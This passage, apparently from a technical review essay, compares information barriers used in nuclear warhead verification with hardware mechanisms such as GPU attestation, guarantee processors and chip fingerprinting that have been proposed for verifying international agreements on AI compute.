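Glaser and colleagues point out that no information barrier would be necessary if a state published a warhead's entire template. Inspectors could measure the warhead openly with their own instrument and compare the result with twelve published numbers (TRIS would have needed 16). Nobody would have to store a secret template or protect one from alteration. Glaser and colleagues do not judge whether any weapon state would agree to this.

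Their "physical public template", a masked punched card, lets the host disclose the template gradually by later agreeing to a mask with more openings. The card, its hash and the program stay the same, and the parties do not need the reference warhead again. For the plutonium ball measured in Nevada, one mask would show that bands 5 to 8 each held fewer than 8,192 of the 262,144 counts, and bands 9 to 12 fewer than 4,096 each. A template that exceeded these limits would be visibly false.

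A fake could still pass such loose limits. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the limits could help confirm bounds on the mass of plutonium, but with a fixed total count they restrict the shape of the spectrum more directly than its strength. Until the host exposes the whole card, the device must still compare the hidden numbers, and the inspector must trust it to do so.

### The objects that both sides still have to trust

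Even with better physics, verification still needs a genuine golden warhead. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* describes an alternative to relying on one item, in which the parties measure a large group that includes warheads the inspector has chosen from deployed missiles. At least some of those should be real, so if all the items match, all are real. The inspector still has to follow the chosen warheads from the missile to the measuring room.

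The slow-neutron method makes custody harder because the explosive around a pit blocks most of the neutrons, so the host must remove the pit first. Hecla and Danagoulian propose that the host take the reference warhead and the candidate apart out of the inspectors' sight, in an area that nothing can enter or leave. Inspectors would then use a Geiger counter to check that only the boxes declared to contain pits are radioactive. They could not watch the work itself, because American trials in the 1960s found that even the least intrusive demonstration would reveal classified design information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*.

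Unlike an electronic barrier, a Princeton bubble detector that has reached N_max holds no secret, so the inspector can examine it after the measurement, which is a large advantage in custody. The researchers counted the bubbles with a camera and commercial software, then checked the results by eye on large prints. Either party could repeat the count with its own equipment. But before the measurement, the host must cover the tubes to hide the preload, and the inspector must make sure that nobody swaps the tubes after it has assigned them.

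Philippe and d'Errico made a version that would reveal a swap by adding microscopic beads to the gel. The beads scatter laser light into a pattern unique to each tube. The inspector privately records the patterns for many laser positions and angles, then brings the tube to the site. After the measurement, the inspector names some of those settings and the host reports the patterns. The host can use its own laser and camera, because it cannot predict the right patterns without the original tube. Any new bubble also changes the pattern, so a match shows that the tube has recorded no neutrons above its energy threshold. This can confirm that a container holds no fissile material, which is easier than proving that a warhead is genuine.

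### Practicality

| Method | Main equipment | Measuring time | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBX II | Sodium-iodide detector and Apple IIe | About 2 minutes | Cobalt and caesium |
| Preloaded bubble detectors | Neutron generator in a shielded room | Ten exposures of about 4 minutes | Steel and aluminium cubes |
| Photon beam and secret foil | Electron accelerator and three germanium detectors | About 1 hour | Uranium and lead plates |
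| Slow neutrons and secret filter | Large accelerator and 15-metre flight path | About 5 minutes per angle | Molybdenum and tungsten |

The times are not directly comparable because the objects differed so much, but the electronic device's equipment is clearly more practical. It only has to detect radiation that the warhead already emits, whereas the other methods send a beam through the warhead. *New High-Tech Method for Dismantling a Nuclear Warhead* (Dizikes, 2019) reports that Danagoulian hopes to shorten the neutron apparatus to five metres, which would make it mobile. Sandia Lab News reports that in a related method, developed at Sandia to compare two objects, a slight misalignment could reveal the objects' outlines.

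Glaser and colleagues suggest that treaty partners first check warheads with a passive template device, then make more demanding measurements on items chosen at random. A host that could fool this electronic device would then risk being caught by a method that did not depend on it.

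## Supplying hardware and firmware separately: Sandia's reprogrammable barrier

Checking some warheads with a second method requires both parties to examine a second device. Sandia National Laboratories, which developed TRIS, has tried to reduce this work with a single barrier that can process data from many kinds of detector. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for the device, which Sandia calls the Modular ReProgrammable Information Barrier. In 2024 the group proposed an unusual arrangement in which the host would supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector would supply the firmware that runs on it.

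### Why Sandia wanted one platform

Nobody knows what a future treaty will allow inspectors to measure. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) points out that a device built for one measurement is of little use if negotiators choose another, and that negotiations leave too little time to develop a replacement. Commercial instruments have become harder to use for verification because most now have wireless links and smartphone interfaces. A treaty might also require several measurements, each with its own device to certify and authenticate. Sandia had already saved some of this work by using its trusted processor in both TRADS and TRIS.

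The 2020 plan divided a measuring device into six modules:

1. a power supply;
2. a detector;
3. electronics that amplify and shape the detector's pulses;
4. a "histogram builder", which sorts the pulses into bands and counts them;
5. a processor, which compares the counts with a template or threshold;
6. an output, which shows only agreed messages.

Data would travel through the modules in one direction only, so a rigged processor could not send a command back to activate a hidden switch in the detector's electronics. This would not block the signal from a radioactive label in the inspected object, because that signal travels in the permitted direction.

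The histogram builder would have only a few bands, whose limits people set by hand on the module. TRIS records 1,024 channels before reducing them to 16, so its electronics collect much more detail than the comparison needs. A histogram builder with 16 bands would never pass that detail to the processor. In 2020 the team still had to work out the minimum number of bands each measurement needed and how to calibrate such a coarse instrument.

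For the 2023 design, Brotz and colleagues chose a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user defines by loading a bitstream. They argued that a microprocessor has functions that the measurement does not need and that an attacker might exploit. In *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (2016), Brotz, Hymel and colleagues had presented the FPGA as a compromise between a custom chip, which has the fewest surplus functions but costs the most, and a general-purpose processor, which costs the least but has the most surplus functions.

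The new design seems to have weakened one of the safeguards in the 2020 plan, which had kept individual pulses away from the processor. Brotz and colleagues wanted the FPGA to operate the whole system, and the firmware they hoped to reuse for different sensors included waveform processing, which handles individual pulses.

### Who supplies what

In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing the supply of hardware and firmware. They kept TRIS's separation between a red side, which processes secrets, and a black side, which communicates with people, but gave each party its own black side.

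| Part | Supplier | Handles secret data |
|---|---|---|
| Red hardware | Host | Yes |
| Red firmware | Inspector | Yes |
| First black side | Host | No |
| Second black side | Inspector | No |

The order in which the parties bring these parts together matters as much as who made them. The following sequence is a reconstruction based on this division and on the usual practice of random selection, not Sandia's own procedure:

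1. The parties agree on a specification, and the host builds a batch of identical red units.
2. The inspector picks some units at random to dismantle at home. The parties seal the others in tamper-indicating containers, which stay with the host.
3. The inspector hands over the firmware. The host reads the source code, generates the bitstream with the same tools and compares it with the inspector's file.
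4. With both parties present, they open a sealed unit, load the firmware, connect the two black sides and test the device on unclassified sources.
5. The device measures the warhead. The red hardware then stays with the host. The inspector can take its own black side home only if the host accepts that nothing except the agreed result has reached it.

The seals in step 2 are essential. Brotz argues in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that the "provider" of equipment is the last party to have sole control of it, whoever made or bought it. If the host could access the sealed hardware while reviewing the firmware, it would have sole control of both and in effect have supplied the whole red side.

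### What the division prevents

This arrangement prevents the host from rewriting the comparison to let a fake pass, and the inspector from hiding a transmitter in the red hardware to get the template. The inspector also reads the result on its own black side, so it does not have to trust the host's display, as it had to with TRIS.

However, the inspector now supplies both the firmware that reads the secret spectrum and a black side that receives the firmware's messages, and the two could work together to leak secret information. If the red side could send any of 16 permitted messages, each could carry four bits, and 72 of them could carry a template of twelve 24-bit numbers. The host can limit this leak by allowing only pass or fail and releasing the answer after a fixed delay. The firmware could then leak only by giving wrong answers, which the host would notice because it knows which items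 are genuine. If both black sides get the same messages, the host has a complete record of what the inspector received.

The host could build hardware that recognises the expected firmware and interferes with it. The inspector can make this harder by handing over the firmware only after the hardware is under seal, or by generating a new bitstream for each visit that places the same circuits in different parts of the chip. But the detector's data must still enter the chip and the result must leave it at known points, so a rigged chip could wait for a measurement to finish and replace "fail" with "pass" in the output. Rigged electronics between the detector and the chip could also send the chip a stored spectrum from a genuine warhead, as a rigged converter could in the Apple IIe.

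Polack and colleagues expected that a processor might need keys for signing data. But attaching a secret code to each result would not prevent the replacement, because the key would have to be in the host's hardware, where a rigged chip could use it. The host would also worry that a code it could not read contained part of the spectrum.

Another suggestion from 2020 addresses the stored spectrum. The parties could take turns supplying successive modules, so that each controls what enters and leaves the other's modules. The inspector could then supply the electronics between the detector and the FPGA, but the host would have to certify another piece of foreign hardware that handles secrets.

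Checking the FPGA itself is difficult. Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025), in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware*, conclude that there are effective methods for finding malicious changes to these chips, but that end users cannot realistically apply them. A weapons laboratory has more resources than an ordinary end user, so it may still be able to check the units that the inspector takes home. The chip may also contain functions that neither party knows about. According to *BRACE*, a paper on a tool for finding such functions, manufacturers commonly leave them undisclosed in FPGAs for self-testing or to hide errors, and tools that examine only the bitstream do not cover them.

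Sandia National Laboratories has patented a way to confirm that an FPGA is running an approved bitstream. *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* (2019) describes a small circuit inside the bitstream that shares a key with an external checker. Both generate a sequence of values from the key, and the sequences match while the approved configuration is running. The checker does not have to read out the configuration, a step that had been one of the hardest parts of NG-TRIS. But this method would not detect a chip that runs the approved configuration and then changes the result.

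### The cost of reprogramming

A reprogrammable device needs a way to load firmware, which adds a way into the barrier. Each new measurement also needs new firmware that both parties have to review. Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders note that turning a circuit description into a bitstream requires complex design software. The host and the inspector can run the same software and get identical files, but identical files prove little if the software inserts something into both.

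Brotz distinguishes exact comparisons, which test whether a file matches a trusted copy bit for bit, from functional comparisons, which test whether, for example, a bitstream does everything in the circuit description and nothing else. The parties need functional comparisons to establish the trusted copy, but Brotz reports that many of the tools for this are still research projects or do not exist. He proposes measuring how often each tool accepts honest designs and how often it rejects deliberately altered ones, but gives no results.

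The parties check the circuit description against the agreed requirements, then the list of connections against the circuit description, and then the bitstream against the list of connections. Each file that passes becomes the reference for the next check. If a tool misses an alteration at one stage, later checks will treat it as part of the approved design.

A fixed, minimal processor such as the 6502 avoids much of this because its layout is known and its program is short. With the reprogrammable barrier, one hardware review can cover several measurements, but a hidden switch in that hardware could then affect all of them.

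Hardware and firmware can be supplied separately without an FPGA. The Apple IIe loads its program from a floppy disk, so the host could supply the computer and the inspector the disk. For a treaty that needs only a short template comparison, this would divide control in the same way, and a laboratory could realistically check the entire processor. An FPGA is worthwhile if the parties need several measurements, or calculations too demanding for a 1 MHz processor.

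We don't know which of these considerations matters most in practice. Sandia presented an update, *Progress Towards the Development of a Modular Reprogrammable Information Barrier* (Polack, Brotz and colleagues), at a 2024 conference, but we found no prototype measurements, error rates or red-team results for the device.

### Barrier development from 2024 to 2026

Sandia was also working on the third generation of TRIS and on barriers that rely less on special hardware. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple prototype that measures a mock warhead and records the data encrypted. Inspectors can take the encrypted data away and run the agreed analysis on it later without seeing what it contains. This removes the need to trust the computer that runs the analysis, but inspectors still have to trust the detector and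 the encryption step.

In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues instead used machine learning on commercial systems. Their software identified weapons-grade nuclear material with more than 90% accuracy. Even at 95% accuracy, it would misjudge about five in every hundred items. A machine-learning model is also harder to review than a comparison of twelve numbers.

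The work that came closest to real warheads used a different approach, the method of comparing two objects that Sandia had been developing since 2016. A single detector sits inside a rotating mask, and the mask is open on one side wherever it is closed on the other. The two objects stand on opposite sides of it. If A and B are the counts from each object without a mask, and f is the fraction of A's radiation that gets through at a given angle, the total count is roughly

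R = f·A + (1 − f)·B.

If both objects would give 1,000 counts, R stays at 1,000 as the mask turns. If B would give only 800, R is 850 when f is 0.25 and 950 when f is 0.75. Real objects have a size and shape, so the full method also detects differences in how the radioactive material is arranged.

The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) describes one version that detects neutrons and another, called COGNIZANT, that detects gamma rays. For a demonstration, the team replaced the digital computer with a simple counter and two alarms, one for counts that are too low and one for counts that are too high. The inspectors may examine the equipment beforehand and set the alarms, but they do not see the counts from the warheads. The counter is therefore still a small information barrier, though much easier to inspect than an FPGA.

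In the laboratory, the team moved two matched radiation sources in circles to imitate larger objects. Identical pairs used circles of 5, 10 and 15 cm radius, and the fakes differed by 2 cm. Marleau says the results agreed with the team's predictions. In August 2025 the team took both versions to the Pantex plant and measured two "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which had no explosives or electrical parts. The team reports confirming a matching pair and distinguishing a different one, but the summary gives no error rates. Because there were only two assemblies, the matching pair was probably one object measured twice, which the plan allowed. Marleau also warns that small fluctuations could reveal design information if an inspector saved the data from many measurements.

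Princeton had moved further towards measurements that avoid secrets. By 2022 its neutron experiment was producing two-dimensional images, and in July 2024 Glaser expected to have enriched uranium for it later that year. The group had also built a device that confirms the *absence* of nuclear weapons, and demonstrated it at a United Nations exercise at a former military site in Switzerland in March 2023. Under a treaty that accepted every declared weapon as genuine, inspectors would use such a device only on items not declared as weapons. The group had earlier given Sandia one of its three IBX units for Sandia's research on barriers. It had also worked with Chinese weapons scientists, but Glaser wrote that such collaboration was no longer possible.

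Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) were working on authentication, including through fuzz testing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs and looks for unexpected behaviour that might indicate tampering. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists the fuzz-testing study by Vavrek and colleagues, published in a journal in December 2025, and a follow-up on gamma spectrometers from January 2026.

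There is no record of two states jointly accepting an information barrier to confirm real warheads under a treaty. Glaser judged in 2024 that 35 years of research had not produced a successful demonstration of a viable system. The United States had demonstrated a device to Russian visitors in 2000, but the visitors did not authenticate it.

Governments have accepted a much simpler instrument. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector on real missiles to check whether a launch canister held one warhead, as on the permitted SS-25, or three, as on the banned SS-20. Polack and colleagues explain that this confirmed the number of warheads but not that they were genuine. New START, which allowed a similar detector, was due to expire in February 2026, according to the Albuquerque Journal.

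## Can an AI chip be inspected in the same way?

A warhead checker gives one answer about one object, but verifying an agreement to limit AI development would require answers about data centres that each hold thousands of processors. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw computer graphics that now do most of the arithmetic in AI.

The prover operates these computers, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. The prover's secrets are its models, training data and code. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider agreements between rival states. In their worst case, the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the data centre's operator all work with one government against the verifier.

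*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI computing. Most of those built into chips report the chip's location, count its calculations, confirm which program it ran, or enforce a limit.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a question and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them. Counting a chip's computation matters because some laws already set thresholds based on amounts of computation. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari found that the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. One proposal for enforcing limits would slow a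 GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

An information barrier is a separate device that measures the secret object, but mechanisms built into an AI chip are part of the object being inspected. The verifier therefore has to trust the measurements that the prover's own hardware makes of itself.

### On-chip attestation

Attestation is the process by which a chip produces signed evidence of the software it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on NVIDIA's GPUs:

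1. Each GPU has a unique private key fused into its hardware, with a certificate that identifies it as a genuine NVIDIA product.
2. When the GPU starts, it loads its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip), checks that the firmware is authentic and measures it.
3. The GPU combines its fused secret with the measurements to create a second pair of keys, the attestation keys.
4. The fused key signs a certificate for the public attestation key, which links the new key to the physical chip.
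5. The GPU uses the private attestation key to sign a report that contains the measurements and identifies the firmware and driver versions.
6. The verifier follows the signatures back to NVIDIA and compares the measurements with trusted reference values.

Attestation shows a customer that a GPU is genuine and running approved firmware, but not which AI model it is training. Baker and colleagues propose building on attestation by having approved system software record each job and sign a certificate for it. The prover could try to disguise a forbidden model as ordinary output, so the software would have to examine activity inside the computing cluster, which is still an unsolved problem. The prover could also withhold certificates. To prevent this, the chips could keep a secure count of certificates issued, or the verifier could check that the declared jobs account for all the available GPU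 time.

For a foreign state, a signed report is meaningful only if several other things are true:

- nobody copied the fused key during manufacture or extracted it afterwards;
- the vendor has not certified a counterfeit chip or signed malicious firmware;
- the first firmware to run measures itself honestly;
- the reference values come from firmware without a hidden switch;
- the chip's circuits follow the firmware's instructions and do nothing else;
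- the approved firmware stays in place between reports.

Sandia's TRIS was also weak on the third condition, because altered firmware can fake a check of its own integrity. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to open sample chips and scan the memory that holds the first firmware to run.

Physical attacks threaten the first condition. Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that NVIDIA did not design its protections to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They suggest an attacker might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope.

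The vendor's nationality also matters. If an American company runs American GPUs and China is the verifier, China has little reason to believe a signature that depends on an American vendor. If a Chinese company runs the same GPUs and the United States is the verifier, the American side may trust the vendor but worry about physical tampering, while the Chinese operator would worry that the vendor had left itself a way to read data or disable the chips. This is the old division between authentication and certification, with the addition of a vendor that the verifier or the operator may distrust.

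Attestation is already useful between parties that trust the vendor. The UK AI Security Institute has used a related technology, confidential computing, in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing private information. But the security record of such technology is mixed. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's protections of this kind. Some products, including the iPhone, have improved, but engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture, so one such flaw could force an operator to replace many expensive GPUs.

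### From 4,237 transistors to 80 billion

Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502 for their warhead checker partly because enthusiasts had mapped all 4,237 of its transistors. Ansari gives a figure of 80 billion for NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. The ratio is

80,000,000,000 / 4,237 ≈ 19 million.

A laboratory that needed one day to check a 6502 would take about 52,000 years to check an H100 at the same speed per transistor. Automated microscopes and repeated circuits would make the actual time far shorter, but the estimate shows why methods that suit a 1970s processor may not transfer. The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's newest design, and later chips are probably larger.

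*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains that an advanced chip has dozens of layers as well as a large number of transistors, and that no known technique can image all the transistors without destroying the chip. There is no known way to prove that two such chips are identical, so opening dozens of samples cannot guarantee that the remaining chips are sound. Laboratories can reliably image simpler chips with a single layer and much larger features. Harack and colleagues recommend research into where the practical limit lies between these extremes.

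### A small security block

An inspector may not need to understand the whole GPU. Verification could depend on a small block of circuits that holds the key, counts operations or checks licences. It would then be more relevant to compare that block with the 6502.

Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie for security blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, or at most about nine times as many as the 6502. A chip would contain around 10,000 of these blocks, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each block would control circuitry that the chip needs to work, and would stop that circuitry when a usage allowance ran out. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, the licensing authority signs a licence that includes it, and the block checks the signature.

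These blocks need to store only a public key, so they contain no secret for an attacker to steal, but the key must be the right one. The random numbers must also be unpredictable, because an operator who could make a block repeat a number could reuse an old licence. An inspector would have to understand only one block design, but would also need evidence that all 10,000 copies follow it.

It is hard to show that the rest of the chip cannot get around the block. Baker and colleagues warn that a security block could be a decoy with no working connection to the circuits it supposedly controls. An inspector would need to establish that the relevant calculations cannot bypass the block, that the signals it counts represent real work, and that other circuits cannot read its key, change its stored values, or cause errors in it, for example by disturbing its power supply. These conditions depend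 on the other 80 billion transistors as well as the block itself.

In TRIS, an inspector could see the steel plate that separated the two computers. On a GPU, the corresponding boundary runs through many layers of microscopic wiring. According to Baker and colleagues, NVIDIA's GPUs have no region reserved for security, and security functions run on a processor that also does other work. Several security experts they interviewed thought a dedicated region would be easier to secure.

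### Opening a sample

The semiconductor industry already reverse-engineers chips to investigate failures and patent disputes. Baker and colleagues propose using the same techniques on a random sample of AI chips. A laboratory would remove each chip's layers one at a time, scan them with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout the designer disclosed. It would then work out the circuit from the layout and check it against the designer's list of connections.

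The verifier would have to check that the chip matches the disclosed design and also search the design itself for backdoors, because the designer might be working for the prover. Mathematical proof can help with small circuits, but it takes a lot of labour and becomes difficult for complex ones. Instead of extracting the circuit from the layout, the verifier could rerun the software that produced the layout, but this may give a different result each time, and designing a single modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

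To save time, a laboratory could take many copies of a chip, strip each one down to a different layer, and scan them all at once. For a chip with 100 layers, this would produce one complete picture from 100 destroyed chips. But the picture would combine parts of different units, and the laboratory can't assume those units are identical. If only one chip had been altered, and only in one layer, the laboratory would find the alteration only if it had stripped that chip to that layer. Scanning every layer of the same unit is more realistic if the laboratory inspects only a security block.

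The verifier could instead watch the chips being made. Baker and colleagues list this as an alternative or addition to sampling, and consider both methods technically ambitious. Harack and colleagues see a political obstacle, because the leading manufacturers and designers depend on trade secrets that foreign observers might learn. The companies' governments would probably treat losing those secrets as a threat to security.

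### The case for mutually trusted chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving verification out of the AI chip, which would avoid much of this problem. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a separate "guarantee processor" and puts both chips in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor could confirm the AI chip's approximate location, limit the computation used for training, or support confidential tests of a model. Its firmware could also enforce rules, and either the chip's owner or a group of states could control changes to them.

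In the version Ansari describes, the guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. Harack and colleagues point out that this arrangement can leave the AI chip outside the trusted computing base. Nobody then has to inspect the chip's billions of transistors, as long as it can communicate only through the guarantee processor. Meeting that condition is the main engineering difficulty, because AI chips exchange data very quickly. Ansari notes that published work has not yet established how much the extra processor would slow them down.

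Both states still have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure. *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests three ways to achieve this. One is for the states to review an existing open-source design for security hardware, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Another is to design a new processor together and require an explanation for every choice. The explanations would address suspicions like those that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

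States that cannot work together could each supply a processor built to the same specification. Data would have to pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other behaved the same way. The states would still need a comparison mechanism that both trust, and a secure enclosure to protect it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures made by different states inside one another. They think this duplication might be affordable if it raised the cost of security from, say, 5% of the system's cost to 10%.

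They consider the enclosure harder to verify than the processor. Engineers can check a processor's logic with mathematical tools, but the science of protecting hardware against physical tampering is less developed. Each bloc of states could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them secure. Exchanging guarantee processors in the same way would be risky, because the maker might be able to use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's computers.

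Aarne and Petrie would also put international observers in the factories, lock the manufacturing equipment to the agreed design, and send finished processors to randomly chosen laboratories for testing. Inspectors would examine about one device in 1,000 in detail and image some or all of those. The chance of selecting at least one altered device would be about 63% if the manufacturer had altered 1,000 of them, but only 0.1% if it had altered one.

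The acceptable number of altered chips depends on the violation. Secretly training a large model would require many, so inspecting a sample of chips is a meaningful deterrent. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. A prover would have good reason to worry about that, since the stolen model would be its own.

### The case against

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that researchers should largely stop pursuing processors that two rival states can both trust. In the 2026 working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that anyone can prove that an advanced chip has not been sabotaged. For instance, changes to a chip's dopants can be nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

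Cankaya also argues that one trustworthy processor would not be enough, because data has to reach it intact. A device that monitors a fibre-optic cable needs another complex chip to turn light into bits, and that chip would need the same scrutiny. Even agencies that need to satisfy only their own government need years and expensive infrastructure to secure the supply of such processors. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months on AI hardware they already own.

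The last argument is Cankaya's historical claim that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and failed with anything beyond extremely minimal custom chips. The record is arguably worse, since the radiation detectors that treaty inspectors used were simple neutron counters. But the record does not show that authentication is technically impossible. The Russian visitors of 2000, for example, did not attempt it. Cankaya also quotes a source that the draft calls a review, but it is the 2016 paper in which Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed their own alternative to electronic barriers.

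Cankaya would instead give each side its own trusted computers and have them check one another's results. Both sides would need to inspect only simple parts without digital logic, such as glass fibre splitters.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) partly supports this case. It discusses a data centre that both sides trust, but finds it unclear what would give them confidence in its hardware. Open-source processors offer a precedent, but they are far slower than leading AI chips. Developing trustworthy equipment might take years of collaboration.

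### Replies to Cankaya

Baker and colleagues answered some of these objections in a report published before Cankaya's draft. They cite research suggesting that laboratories may be able to find even sabotage that adds no digital logic, if they concentrate on selected parts of a chip. They also argue that verification does not require a general-purpose machine. A processor and operating system made only for checking AI agreements could leave out many functions, making both easier to inspect and analyse mathematically.

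They also concede that the security features in current AI chips probably have flaws that the prover could exploit, and that fixing this might mean replacing millions of chips. They think states could start with other methods of verification and introduce trustworthy chips later. Cankaya's requirement of weeks or months rules out replacing the chips as a first step, but not as a long-term project.

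Another of Cankaya's arguments supports the opposing side. Cankaya assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to go undetected, so verification can deter cheating without making it impossible. The same reasoning applies to opening a random sample of chips. A manufacturer might decide not to alter thousands of guarantee processors if it faced a substantial chance of exposure, even though inspectors could never prove that every processor was sound. This works only if the laboratory can recognise an alteration, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its design description as an unsolved research problem. A blind trial, in which a laboratory examined chips that might contain deliberate alterations, would provide some evidence of whether laboratories can detect them.

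The proposals are also more alike than Cankaya's recommendation suggests. Aarne and Petrie pair two processors from rival states, so neither processor needs the trust of both. Their design still needs a comparison and an enclosure that both states trust, whereas Cankaya tries to limit mutual trust to simple physical parts and guarding the site.

Cankaya's case is strong for leading AI chips and for agreements that must work soon. It is weaker for a small, purpose-built security processor that has large features and is sampled in quantity. Such a processor would be much closer to the 6502 than to an H100, but it would be useful only if the verifier could also show that the AI chip cannot bypass it.

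### Identifying a GPU without a stored key

For location checks, the narrower question is whether the chip that answers is the one the verifier registered. An operator who extracts the secret key from a GPU can move the GPU elsewhere and leave another computer to answer in its place. Tee and Happel propose identifying the GPU by small physical differences from manufacturing.

The program makes different parts of the GPU compete to increase a shared counter. Each part records the number it reads, and the order in which the parts reach the counter depends partly on the individual chip. The verifier supplies a seed, a starting number that changes the delays and which parts compete. Before each GPU is sold, the verifier registers its responses to many seeds. It later asks for the response to one of those seeds that it has not used in an earlier check, so the operator cannot simply return an old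 answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs for registration and the other two for identification, and averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. Identification from a single run was correct 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two runs raised the accuracy to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

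These intervals come from repeated measurements on 24 chips, so they do not show how often two chips among millions would look alike, or whether a chip's fingerprint would still match after transport, ageing or a change in temperature. Tee and Happel identify all of these as questions for further work. Registration could also be slow. Using a new seed each day for five years would require about 1,800 seeds, and with eight runs per seed at 2.9 seconds each, registering one GPU would take about 12 hours.

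Timing is a more serious problem. An operator who could run the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 2,900 km and back in that time, so the operator could move the GPU that far without increasing the total delay. Tee and Happel recognise that optimising the program or overclocking the chip could create such a margin. They also say the method is secure only if nobody can simulate the GPU quickly enough to answer without it.

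In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measure how long different parts of a GPU take to reach its memory. They tested five rented GPUs, each a different model. On one, the pattern of delays typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. They report 100% accuracy in telling chips apart, but they tested this on only two GPUs, which were different products with different numbers of processing units. They acknowledge that this does not show the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

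Their location test was more impressive. They timed signals to a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, from 169 points around the world and discarded one impossible result. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the GPU within 79 km of where that signal was sent. Together, the remaining measurements placed it within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. But an operator who controls the machine can refuse to run the test or cut the power, and Alpay and Alpay do not claim their method is tamper-proof. The memory pattern is also meant to stay the same, so an operator might record and replay it. Tee and Happel's changing seeds are designed to prevent such replay.

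A physical fingerprint can show only that the same object is still present, as the weld pattern does for TRIS's steel can. It would not reveal a hidden switch built into a GPU at the factory, because the GPU would still match its fingerprint.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rates the 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

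| Task | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Report location | Software that times replies | Near-term |
| Count computation | Meter built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Confirm the program | Attestation of AI workloads | Requires R&D |
| Enforce a limit | Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Inspect in person | Visits to data centres and factories | Currently deployable |

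Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not on new tests, and some of the evidence is getting old. Ansari rated attestation low partly because GPUs could not yet protect a job spread across several chips. Harack and colleagues report that NVIDIA advertised this ability for its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. That would remove a technical limit but would not give a foreign state any more reason to trust NVIDIA's keys. The rating for location checks also looks generous for a treaty between rivals, since it is based on the assumption that the prover cannot extract the key or imitate the chip. The high rating for visits covers inspecting buildings and equipment, so it does not resolve Harack and colleagues' doubts about seeing inside a finished chip.

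Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, not make it impossible, which is the standard that international nuclear inspectors apply. But Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the system would have been ready between late 2031 and 2034.

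## Small monitoring devices outside the AI chip

AI chips with built-in meters would take years to reach most data centres, but Cankaya's alternative works with existing hardware. The verifier records everything that passes between the data centre and the outside world, without having to trust the AI chips. The prover could still run a secret job, but it would have to send the results out over a monitored link.

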